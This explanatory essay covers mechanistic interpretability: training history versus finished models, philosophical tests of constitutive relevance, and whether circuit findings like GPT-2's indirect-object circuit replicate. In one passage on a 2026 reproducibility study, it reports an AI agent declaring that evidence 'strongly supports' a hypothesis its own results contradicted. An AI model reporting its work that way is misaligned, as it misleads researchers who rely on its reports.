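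Examining a circuit can reveal which algorithm a model uses, but not why training produced that one. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, describes two machines that multiply correctly. One uses the method taught in schools, and the other adds a number to itself again and again, so it takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. Side effects like this difference in timing help us tell the algorithms apart. To find out why a model learned one algorithm and not another, researchers have to vary the training. Biderman and colleagues describe a study in which Qin and colleagues trained models on text of varying grammatical complexity and found that the mixture determined whether the models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

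Circuits still help answer these questions. If researchers know that the finished model depends on a labelling head, they can look for the checkpoint at which the head started labelling and the kinds of training text on which labelling improved the model's predictions.

### Interpretability creationism

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, calls the habit of examining only finished models "interpretability creationism" in her 2023 essay of that name in The Gradient. She compares it to studying animals without considering evolution, and warns that researchers who look only at the final model may mistake a pleasing story for an explanation.

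A hand-blown glass often has a rough mark on its base, where a rod held it while the maker finished the rim. The mark has no function now, but someone who had seen only the finished glass might guess that it stops the glass from slipping. Saphra argues that a network may also contain vestigial parts, which mattered earlier in training but have since lost their function, and parts that are only side effects of training.

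Experiments on the finished model may not identify such parts. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes two ways these experiments can mislead. Removing a vestigial part might damage a model because other parts have adapted to it, for example by cancelling the noise it produces. Removing a part might also do no damage even though the model could not have reached its final state without that part.

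Saphra's main example is class-selective neurons. In a network that classifies images, a neuron is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class, such as cats, than to others. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the usual measure is

selectivity = (*f* − *r*) ÷ (*f* + *r*)

where *f* is the neuron's average response to its favourite class and *r* is its average response to the rest. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. It is tempting to assume that a network recognises cats by means of such neurons. But several studies found that ablating them in finished networks did little harm.

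Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation cannot show whether a network needs to learn selective neurons, since it removes them from a network that trained with them in place. Instead, they discouraged selectivity during training by adding a penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + penalty strength × average selectivity

A penalty on selectivity with a strength of 1 lowered average selectivity in ResNet18, an 18-layer network, from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy on a set of small images from 51.57% to 53.60%. Strengths above 3.5 reduced accuracy. In a different network trained on other images, the penalty did not improve accuracy, but it could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy.

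To study why networks learn selective neurons, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked a ResNet-50 through 90 epochs, or passes through its training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and intermediate layers. Ablating the selective neurons in those layers did more damage early in training than later. They concluded that the selective neurons that remain in those layers after training are left over from its early stages.

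Their other experiments show that these neurons were useful early in training. A penalty of strength 20 on the early and intermediate layers reduced accuracy if it applied from the start, but had little effect if it began after one epoch or later. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that the neurons provide a crude shortcut while the network is still simple, but they don't know why later learning benefits. When they removed the penalty after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered, so the neurons were not indispensable. In the last group of layers, selective neurons remained important throughout training.

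Saphra told Quanta Magazine, in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), that preventing selective neurons from developing improves a model's performance. That was true of ResNet18 with a moderate penalty on selectivity, but a strong penalty from the start of training made ResNet-50 worse. The example also supports the creationism argument less than it first seems to, because researchers had already learned from ablating finished networks that many selective neurons mattered little. They learned why the neurons were there by studying training.

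Another of Saphra's examples is more convincing. Her colleagues trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the finished models fell into clusters that behaved differently on new kinds of text. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in different regions of the space of possible weights. But one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. The team could not tell which from the finished models alone, so they looked at earlier checkpoints. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which supported the trapping explanation, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

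### What we can learn without the history

Cummins's work suggests that we can understand a finished system without knowing its history. He explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they are organised. For example, an assembly line can make a product because each station does a simple task and the tasks happen in the right order, and we can understand this without knowing who built the line.

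A simple argument supports him on a large class of questions. Suppose someone copies the weights of the later checkpoint into a new network that has never been trained. If both networks run in the same way, the copy gives the same probabilities for every prompt and responds identically to every ablation. Whatever explains how the original picks "Oslo" must therefore also explain how the copy does, though their histories differ. Similarly, two glasses with the same shape, material and stresses will break under the same knock, however they were made.

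The history of a model's training can be evidence for an explanation of how the model works, though it is not part of that explanation. Some language models represent words more similarly if the words are closely linked in the grammar of a sentence. This might mean that the models represent grammar, or only that words such as "football" and "match" often occur together. Saphra considers the grammatical explanation more likely for some models because they learn long-distance links between words more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

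Saphra accepts that some claims require no study of training, such as the claim that certain neurons respond to a certain property. She also says that establishing causes requires experiments, not just watching a model train. But she told Quanta Magazine that we need to know why a model works as it does to predict its future behaviour. A model's weights are enough in principle to predict its response to any prompt, but nobody understands a large model's weights that well, and its training history may suggest where it will fail.

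Researchers can learn from the finished model alone which algorithm it uses, which parts it depends on and which prompts will make it fail. They need its training history to explain why it acquired a capability, why it did so when it did and why it learned that particular algorithm, or to show that a part is left over from early training. They also need to understand training to predict what the next model will be like. Biderman and colleagues note that an account of the training process can apply to any model the process produces, while a circuit in one finished model may be unique to that model.

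## What makes a component part of the mechanism?

The constitutive explanation of the Oslo capability names three attention heads. A small transformer might have 144, in 12 layers of 12, and many of the others will be active while it answers. Some may respond to the names and cities without affecting the answer. Other components, such as the embedding, affect every answer the model gives. A researcher who claims that the three heads form the mechanism therefore needs a test of constitutive relevance, which separates a mechanism's parts from the rest of the model. Interpretability researchers have no agreed test. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description either. Philosophers of science have proposed a test and argued about it for nearly two decades.

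### Changing the part and changing the whole

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver based a test on what neuroscientists do in the laboratory. Craver called it mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it as three conditions, which together are enough to show that a component is relevant:

1. The component is part of the system.
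2. Some change to the component's activity changes the system's behaviour.
3. Some change to the system's behaviour changes the component's activity.

Both changes must be possible "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". They must also be what the philosopher James Woodward calls ideal interventions. An ideal intervention on one thing, made to test its effect on another, can affect the second only through the first. For example, someone testing whether a switch controls a lamp must not also jog the lamp's loose plug.

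Craver and colleagues use the example of a worm, *C. elegans*, that backs away when something touches its head. In a bottom-up experiment, a researcher removes a touch-sensitive neuron and finds that the worm no longer backs away. In a top-down experiment, the researcher taps the worm's head and records the neuron firing.

Each test excludes some things that the other would let in. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform mental tasks, so it passes the top-down test. But Craver argued that the rise is not part of the mechanism, because preventing it would not stop anyone from performing the task. His formal rule is more cautious. A component that fails both tests is irrelevant, but failing only one leaves the question open. By that rule, the blood-flow result is inconclusive, and so is a single ablation that has no effect.

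An attention head in a network easily meets the first condition. The computer's power supply does not, although cutting the power would stop the model from answering. Ablation and patching test the second condition.

The third is harder to translate, because nobody can directly adjust a model's ability to match residents with cities. One option is to compare the model's activations when it uses the ability with its activations on a matched control prompt. "Ana lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Rome. Cal lives in" differs from the Ana prompt by one word, but doesn't say where Cal lives. The copying head should behave differently on the two prompts. The labelling head will behave the same on both, because it acts before the point where they diverge. A control for that head has to change the earlier sentences, as in "Ana knows Ben. Oslo beats Rome. Ana lives in".

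Alternatively, a researcher can train a copy of the model until it stops matching residents with cities, then check whether the three heads still label, carry and copy. Training a second copy for equally long on unrelated text would show how much the heads change from further training alone. The result could still mislead, because the training might leave all three heads intact and block their output in the last layer.

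Circuit researchers routinely use ablation, patching and comparisons between prompts. Training a capability away to find its parts seems much less common. Neuroscientists rarely do anything comparable. "Deprivation experiments" suppress the behaviour of the whole and look for changes in the parts, but Craver set them aside in a footnote to the 2007 book because they were so rare.

### The fat-handedness objection

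*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) argues that no experiment can meet the third condition. A system's behaviour cannot change unless something about its parts changes too, so any intervention that changes the behaviour also changes at least one part. Most philosophers in this debate deny that a whole can cause changes in its own parts, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. The intervention must then change the part by a route that doesn't go through the behaviour, which Woodward's definition forbids. An intervention that changes two things by separate routes is called fat-handed.

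Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The touch makes certain cells release potassium and lose pressure. This process is the folding, so the touch does not first cause the folding and then affect the cells through it. Training a capability away is fat-handed in the same sense. Gradient descent changes the weights of the heads and other components, and the capability disappears because of those changes.

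If a part must meet the third condition and nothing can, no mechanism has any parts. One solution is to accept that wholes and parts cause changes in each other, but few philosophers do. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead adopt Woodward's looser 2011 definition of an intervention, which permits these experiments. To keep constitution from counting as causation, they add that a change in a cause must be able to come before the change in its effect. They treat the fat-handedness as evidence.

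If a head and the capability change together in a single experiment, that is weak evidence that the head is part of the mechanism, since the intervention might have caused both changes. The evidence is stronger if researchers keep finding new ways to disrupt the capability, such as rewording the prompt, adding noise or training the model further, and every one also changes at least one of the three heads. The best explanation would then be that the capability consists of what those heads do. If one method disrupted the capability without changing any of the three heads, the set would be incomplete. Researchers cannot try every method, so the conclusion is always provisional.

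### Matched experiments

Craver and colleagues responded in 2021 by redescribing the experiments. They treat the system's behaviour as a process that begins with an input and ends with an output. In a top-down experiment, the researcher supplies the input and does not need to intervene on the whole. Their new test, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions that are jointly sufficient for relevance:

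| Condition | Example: the copying head |
|---|---|
| Blocking the component while supplying the input changes or prevents the output | Ablating the head on the Ana prompt stops the model from answering "Oslo" |
| Stimulating the component produces the output | Inserting the head's output from the Ana run into an unrelated run produces "Oslo" |
| When the input leads to the output, the component is active | The head copies "Oslo" when the model answers the Ana prompt |
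| The component's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments | The inserted output is one that the head normally produces |

The last condition is needed because one thing can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the head never kills it. In a network, multiplying an attention head's output by 20 may have effects that no prompt could produce through that head. Setting the output to zero may also have such effects if it is never close to zero in normal use. Patching is less likely to cause this problem, because the head did produce the inserted output on some prompt.

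Whether a component passes can depend on the choice of prompts. The labelling head's output from the Ana run restores "Oslo" in a run where the two residents have swapped cities, but not in an unrelated run. A researcher who tried only the unrelated prompt could wrongly conclude that the labelling head cannot control the answer.

Craver and colleagues say that a component that passes the test lies causally between the input and the output, and that this position is what makes it constitutively relevant. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this turns constitution into a kind of causation. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* likewise argues that the new version of the account is coherent only because it gives up what was distinctive about constitution.

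Baumgartner and Casini also point out that the new test cannot show that something is not part of the mechanism, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Craver ruled out the rise in blood flow in 2007, but the new test leaves open whether it is part of the mechanism.

They also construct a case in which a component passes every condition although the input never affects the output through it. A version for networks might involve two heads, H and K, and three kinds of prompt:

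| Kind of prompt | What head H does | What the answer depends on | Condition that H passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Is active whatever the question | H and K together | Blocking H prevents the answer |
| Dialogue | Is inactive whatever the question | H alone | Stimulating H produces the answer |
| Lists | Responds to the question | K alone | H is active when the model answers |

If the researcher runs each experiment on a different kind of prompt, H passes them all, even though the question doesn't affect the answer through H on any kind of prompt. Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the background conditions stable, blocking the other route, and checking whether the input still makes a difference. In a network, the researcher can hold K at its output on a control prompt, change the question, and see whether the answer changes.

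Mutual manipulability doesn't work in its original form, because nobody can intervene on the whole without also intervening on its parts. It still provides a good method for showing that a component belongs to a mechanism, provided that researchers run the experiments on the same prompts. The complaint about causation matters less for networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers can draw a network as a graph, with components as nodes and flows of information as connections. The graph shows which routes exist from the question to the answer, and researchers can intervene to test whether a change in the question affects the answer through a particular route.

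The lack of a test for irrelevance is a more serious problem. A researcher who claims that three heads form the mechanism also claims that the other 141 do not belong to it. Even a circuit with a high faithfulness score may include heads that contribute nothing.

### Redundancy and background conditions

Suppose that another seed produces a model with two copying heads, A and B. A third head, C, responds to the residents' names but has no effect on the answer. The model also has a normalisation layer, which rescales the residual stream so that its numbers stay in the range that later components need. The researcher counts an answer as correct if the right city is more probable than any other token, so accuracy can fall far below 50%. For comparison, the model also completes proverbs. With invented figures:

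| What the experimenter removes | Accuracy on cities | Accuracy on proverbs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 80% |
| Head A | 95% | 80% |
| Head B | 95% | 80% |
| Head C | 95% | 80% |
| Heads A and C | 95% | 80% |
| Heads A and B | 10% | 80% |
| Normalisation layer | 0% | 0% |

Someone who removed one component at a time and trusted the results would conclude that A, B and C are irrelevant and that the normalisation layer is the mechanism. They would be right about C only by luck, since removing A, B or C gives the same result.

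Human kidneys pose the same problem for Craver and colleagues' test. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one has no visible effect unless the body is under strain. Craver and colleagues accept that both kidneys belong to the mechanism and that their test will often miss redundant parts.

Removing heads in pairs would reveal A and B, but 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Recording the heads' activity first shortens the search. If the activity of only 12 heads differs between the task and a matched control, only 66 pairs need testing. But a badly chosen control might lead the researcher to leave out a head that matters.

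Even the double ablation does not tell us whether both heads normally work, as kidneys do, or whether B is a backup that does little until A is missing. Suppose that each head adds directly to the margin of the right city over the wrong one, and that a small positive margin is usually not enough for a correct answer:

| | A's contribution | B's contribution | Margin after removing A | Margin after removing A and freezing B |
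|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads normally work | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| B is a backup | +4 | +0.2 | +3.8 | +0.2 |

Freezing B means holding it at its output from the undamaged run. If both heads normally contribute, removing A cuts the margin from 6 to 3, even though accuracy stays the same. If B is a backup, removing A barely changes the margin unless the researcher also freezes B to prevent it from compensating. Baumgartner and Gebharter assume that experimenters cancel out this kind of compensation, and say that mutual manipulability requires them to do so. This may be difficult in biology, but in a network it takes only one more patch.

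Whether a backup head like B is part of the mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. B has almost no influence on the answer in the undamaged model, so it contributes little to an explanation of how the model normally finds the city. But it is essential to explaining why the model still finds the city without A.

The normalisation layer raises a different problem, on which philosophers disagree. In 2007, Craver distinguished components from background conditions. People cannot complete a word from its first letters if their heart stops, but the heart is not part of the mechanism for completing words. In 2021, Craver and colleagues counted some stable structures as parts, such as a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Pedalling cannot move the bicycle without the bracket, even though nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket.

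Baumgartner and Casini reply that cycling also depends on gravity and the friction of the road. To include the bracket but exclude gravity, Craver and colleagues would need the parthood condition, which they had dropped. Baumgartner and Casini's own account, No De-Coupling, develops the idea of treating fat-handedness as evidence. It defines a mechanism's parts as the members of minimal sets. Every cause of the phenomenon must also affect at least one member of such a set, and this must remain true however many more causes researchers examine. On this account both kidneys are parts, though possibly in different minimal sets. The bracket is not a part, because what makes the bicycle move does not affect it. *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* describes the reasoning as an inference to the best explanation of why nobody can separate the phenomenon from its parts.

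The normalisation layer is inside the model, so requiring a component to be part of the model would not exclude it. The proverb test shows that the layer is not specific to cities, but that is not enough to exclude it either, because a copying head might also help the model follow recipes and still be part of how it answers "Oslo".

Patching the normalisation layer is more informative than removing it. The factor by which it rescales the stream varies from prompt to prompt, so the researcher can run the Ana prompt with the factor from the Ben prompt. If the model still answers "Oslo", the difference between the questions does not affect the answer through that factor. Patching both copying heads in the same way would change the answer to "Rome". In that case, the layer is a background condition when explaining why the model outputs "Oslo" rather than "Rome", though it may well be part of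 the explanation of why the model outputs a city rather than gibberish.

### Treating networks as mechanisms

Philosophers who apply this work to AI have mostly discussed how to find a network's parts. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by dividing what a system does into simpler functions, finding which parts perform them, and testing the result by experiment.

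Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. It contains a circuit of about 50,000 parameters in five layers that detects curves by combining simple edge filters into lines and lines into curves. In a top-down test, Olah's team gave the network artificial images and found that the curve-detecting neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled or unfilled. One member of the team then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same design, and its neurons responded much as the originals did.

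Kästner and Crook consider the hand-built network a severe test, one that a false account of the circuit would probably have failed. The result is strong evidence about how InceptionV1 detects curves, but finding out whether the model relies on those curves to recognise a car would require intervening on InceptionV1 itself.

Kästner and Crook argue that the parts of a network need not be single neurons or layers, and that only experiments can show how far a given network is divisible. They are responding to the common objection that networks spread each function over too many components to be divided into parts. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes a study in which Anthropic researchers divided the activity of a 512-neuron layer in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, patterns that each correspond to something like legal language or DNA sequences.

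This reply makes relevance harder to test. If one neuron contributes to many features, ablating it disturbs all of them, and a drop in accuracy does not show which one mattered. Williams and colleagues note that attention heads also often don't correspond to meaningful functions. A head can therefore pass the tests because of one thing it does, while the rest of its activity is unrelated to the task.

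Rabiza also considers whether a network is a mechanism at all, since it is a mathematical description and not a physical object with parts. Rabiza treats the description as a mechanism sketch that leaves out the hardware. That seems sufficient for the tests above, because ablating a head has the same effect on the answer whichever chip does the calculation. Williams and colleagues mention other critics who prefer causal explanations that do not appeal to mechanisms. These critics could still use ablation and patching results, but would not need to decide whether the normalisation layer is a part or a background condition.

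### Relevance at one time

Rabiza lists back-propagation, the procedure that calculates the slopes of the loss, among the activities of a network's components. But back-propagation happens during training, not when a finished model answers a prompt, so it belongs to a mechanism for learning. Learning is a different phenomenon from answering, and its mechanism has different parts, including the training text and the update rule.

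Constitutive relevance holds at a particular time. Each test in this section applies to one set of weights, and its results can change as the weights do. Suppose that at step 5,000 a head called D does the copying. Removing D lowers accuracy from 70% to 12%, while removing A and B has no effect. By step 10,000, A and B do the copying and removing D has no effect. Such turnover occurs in real models.

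Tests on the finished model would correctly exclude D from its mechanism. But the model may have needed D to learn, which is the situation Saphra warned about. If D was the first head to read the labels, the model might never have learned to write them without it. A and B, which are essential now, may have played no part in that learning.

The researcher could ablate D at every checkpoint to find out when the model depended on it. That would show what the capability consisted of at each step, but not whether D led to the circuit that replaced it. To test that, the researcher would have to remove D partway through training and then continue training.

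## Do circuit findings hold up when tested again?

Suppose that a second team studies the later checkpoint and reports that the three-head circuit does not replicate. They may have run the first team's code and got different numbers, or used other prompts and found other heads. Alternatively, the circuit may have done badly on a harder test, or some other set of heads may have done just as well. Each result counts against something different:

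| What the second team finds | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The same analysis of the same model gives a different result | The original report, which may contain an error or leave out a step |
| A new sample of prompts, or a new wording, gives a different circuit | The method of finding circuits, unless the model really works differently on the new prompts |
| A stricter test gives the circuit a lower score | The circuit, if the test matches what the first team claimed |
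| A control, such as a random set of heads, does as well as the circuit | The evidence for the circuit, which may still be correct |

The language-model circuit that researchers have studied most is one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### Finding the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes a prompt that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and appears twice. The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of them, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56.

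A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced the model's answer backwards with path patching and found 26 attention heads, out of 144, that do something similar. The main steps are:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They look back to the first "John" and pass on its position.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where they steer later heads away from "John".
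3. Name-mover heads attend to the names and copy what they attend to. Because the S-inhibition heads have steered them away from "John", they mostly copy "Mary".

Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name by a second route. Unlike the name movers, two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the experimenters knocked out all three main name movers, the margin fell by only 5% because eight backup name movers took over.

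Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs in most of their experiments. GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit does not fully explain how the model gets from the prompt to the answer.

### The original tests

To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that mention three different names. No name is repeated in those prompts, so the average doesn't indicate which name is the subject. It does preserve what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. They then applied three tests.

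Faithfulness compares the circuit's average margin with the model's. The two differed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's margin.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the experimenter removes the same set of heads, K, from both:

incompleteness = | circuit's margin without K − model's margin without K |

If a circuit omits the backup heads, removing the name movers will ruin the circuit but hardly affect the model. Wang and colleagues checked for such gaps by removing the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and the model and comparing their margins. The difference was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst K found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. The researchers could not interpret most of these sets.

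Minimality requires that removing any head makes a difference, at least once certain other heads have been removed. Removing each head changed the margin by at least 1% of the original margin.

A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers had a margin within 0.1 of the model's. This made it more faithful than the full circuit, but it did worse on completeness in tests that removed random sets or whole classes of heads. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that a circuit contains all the relevant parts.

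The circuit also led to a prediction about the intact model. If GPT-2 small uses repetition to rule out the subject, then repeating the indirect object should make it choose the subject more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in the middle of the prompt, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model rated the subject as more likely than the indirect object 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject instead. This is good evidence for the general account because it involves no ablation, although Wang and colleagues grant that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

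### Running the code again

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. Over 90% of the 30 projects they examined had at least one reproducibility failure. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects and people only ten, so this figure is not a failure rate for the published literature. Many of the failures were missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which can stop code from running without making the study's conclusion false. Some problems in the human-written projects were more serious, such as code that did not include two of the analyses reported in the paper.

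One of the AI-written projects tried to replicate the circuit for indirect objects. The circuit it tested retained −4.2% of the model's margin, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. The AI agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. The failure lies in this replication, not in the published circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the published circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99% of new prompts.

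### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The original figure of 87% is the circuit's margin divided by the model's. Many later studies also subtract what is left when the circuit is empty, meaning that the experimenter has ablated everything a circuit could contain:

faithfulness = (circuit's margin − empty circuit's margin) ÷ (model's margin − empty circuit's margin)

A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. The score depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing components. Suppose that the full model's margin on the Ana prompt is 4, and the researcher tests the three-head circuit in three ways, with these invented results:

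| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Circuit's margin | Empty circuit's margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output over many prompts | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 ÷ 4 = 0.90 |
| Output from a prompt about other people and cities | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60 |
| Output from the Ben prompt | 2.4 | −4 | 6.4 ÷ 8 = 0.80 |

The model and the circuit are the same in every row. The circuit does equally well in the last two rows, but its score is higher in the last row because the empty circuit does worse there.

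The effect on real circuits can be just as large. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the published circuit for indirect objects scored 0.956 when the replacements were average outputs, but 0.644 when they were outputs from individual prompts with three different names (resample ablation).

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with several combinations of methods. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the faithfulness score rose substantially. Resample ablation generally lowered it. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination.

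Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average margin is 98% of the model's. But if we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 1,000%, which average to about 538%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts.

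Some of these results count against the circuit. Ablating connections while keeping track of token positions is the most direct test of what Wang and colleagues proposed, and it gave a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, so the circuit is probably missing something that reduces that advantage in the model.

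Results depend on the replacement value because each replacement tests a different claim. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from ordinary programs, whose correct circuits were known in advance. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens. The circuit needs this connection if the test is to set it to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if the test is to substitute its value from another prompt, which has the same positions. Three automatic methods had seemed to miss parts of the correct circuits, but all three recovered them perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to find the circuits and to define the correct answer.

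A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 small output a name at all should replace component outputs with zeros. Replacing them with their averages is better for finding what makes the model choose one name over the other.

### Strict tests and random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests:

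- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** After the experimenter removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection that the experimenter has added at random.

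Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. The circuit for indirect objects failed all three, and an induction circuit in a small trained transformer failed only the equivalence test.

Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence against a circuit. A circuit whose margin was always 1% lower than the model's would fail because it never outperformed the model, even though it would be an excellent approximation. Failing the independence test is more informative, because it means that the rest of GPT-2 small still contains information relevant to the task after the circuit is removed.

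Shi and colleagues could also delete about 20% of the circuit's connections without much effect on its faithfulness. This need not contradict the original finding that every head matters, because Wang and colleagues tested heads, not connections, and could remove other heads first. A backup head therefore counted if it mattered once the main name movers were gone. Shi and colleagues removed connections from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup head has little effect.

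The circuit did much better against random controls. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, probably because a random selection of that size usually leaves out something essential. Removing the circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. The heads that Wang and colleagues found are clearly important for the task, even though the circuit has gaps and some unnecessary connections.

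### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test set. A circuit that explains how the model chooses between the names should usually make the same mistakes. They compared the model with the published circuit and with circuits from three automatic methods, replacing the outputs of everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The published circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

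There are only two possible answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right name instead. All four circuits did this on most of the prompts that the model got wrong, so they do not explain those errors. Ordinary scores are barely affected because the errors are so rare. A program that always gave the right name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of the prompts without explaining anything about the model.

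The model's errors might be close calls that any small disturbance would reverse. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers on which the model's margin was equally narrow. The gap between errors and correct answers persisted for every circuit they tested on indirect objects, but it shrank or disappeared in some other tasks.

They then searched for what the published circuit lacked. They added back the outputs of 63 head-and-position combinations and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Making the original circuit generally more likely to choose the subject reproduced only 20.4%.

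One of the missing influences came from the object in the sentence. In some prompts, information about a word such as "bone" changed how the S-inhibition heads worked, and the name movers copied the wrong name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with its value from a version of the prompt that used "snack" instead, they restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced.

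This is the clearest evidence that the original circuit is incomplete. It also supports the central part of the account, because the missing components cause errors largely by acting on the S-inhibition and name-mover heads that Wang and colleagues identified. The result does not extend to every circuit. In a small transformer tested on predicting the next argument name in Python documentation, one automatically found circuit reproduced the model's errors slightly more often than its correct answers.

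### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Automatic methods generally search for circuits with high faithfulness scores, which helps only if better circuits get better scores. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. They calculated a standard faithfulness score, which measures how close a circuit's probabilities are to the model's. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. The score misranks a pair if the circuit with the better score agrees with the model less often.

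In one experiment, they took the published circuit for indirect objects and swapped some of its connections for others. The score misranked 6.1% of the resulting pairs with resample ablation and 24.7% with average outputs. They also compared circuits that four automatic methods found for four language-model tasks. With resample ablation, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method.

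Their explanation is that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs that the circuit's own components receive. A circuit may perform better on these artificial inputs even though it is a worse account of the intact model. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the signals that the ablation had replaced, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one combination led to the better circuit being ranked higher, and did so again on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of signals was enough.

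This supports the explanation, but it is not yet a usable remedy. The search accepted a combination only if it favoured the better circuit, so it works only when the better circuit is already known. Geng and colleagues also measured agreement with the model under resample ablation, so their standard for the better circuit may suffer from some of the same distortion. Many of the mistakes were also small. Among the automatically found circuits, when the score picked the worse one under resample ablation, that circuit agreed with the model only about one or two percentage points less often on average than the better one.

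The misrankings weaken the argument that a circuit must be right because it scored higher than the alternatives, but they do not show that any particular circuit is wrong.

### New samples and new wordings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the circuits themselves change. They mostly used EAP-IG, a popular method that estimates the effect of patching every connection from the slopes of the model's output, which is much faster than patching them one at a time. They compared circuits by their overlap:

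overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

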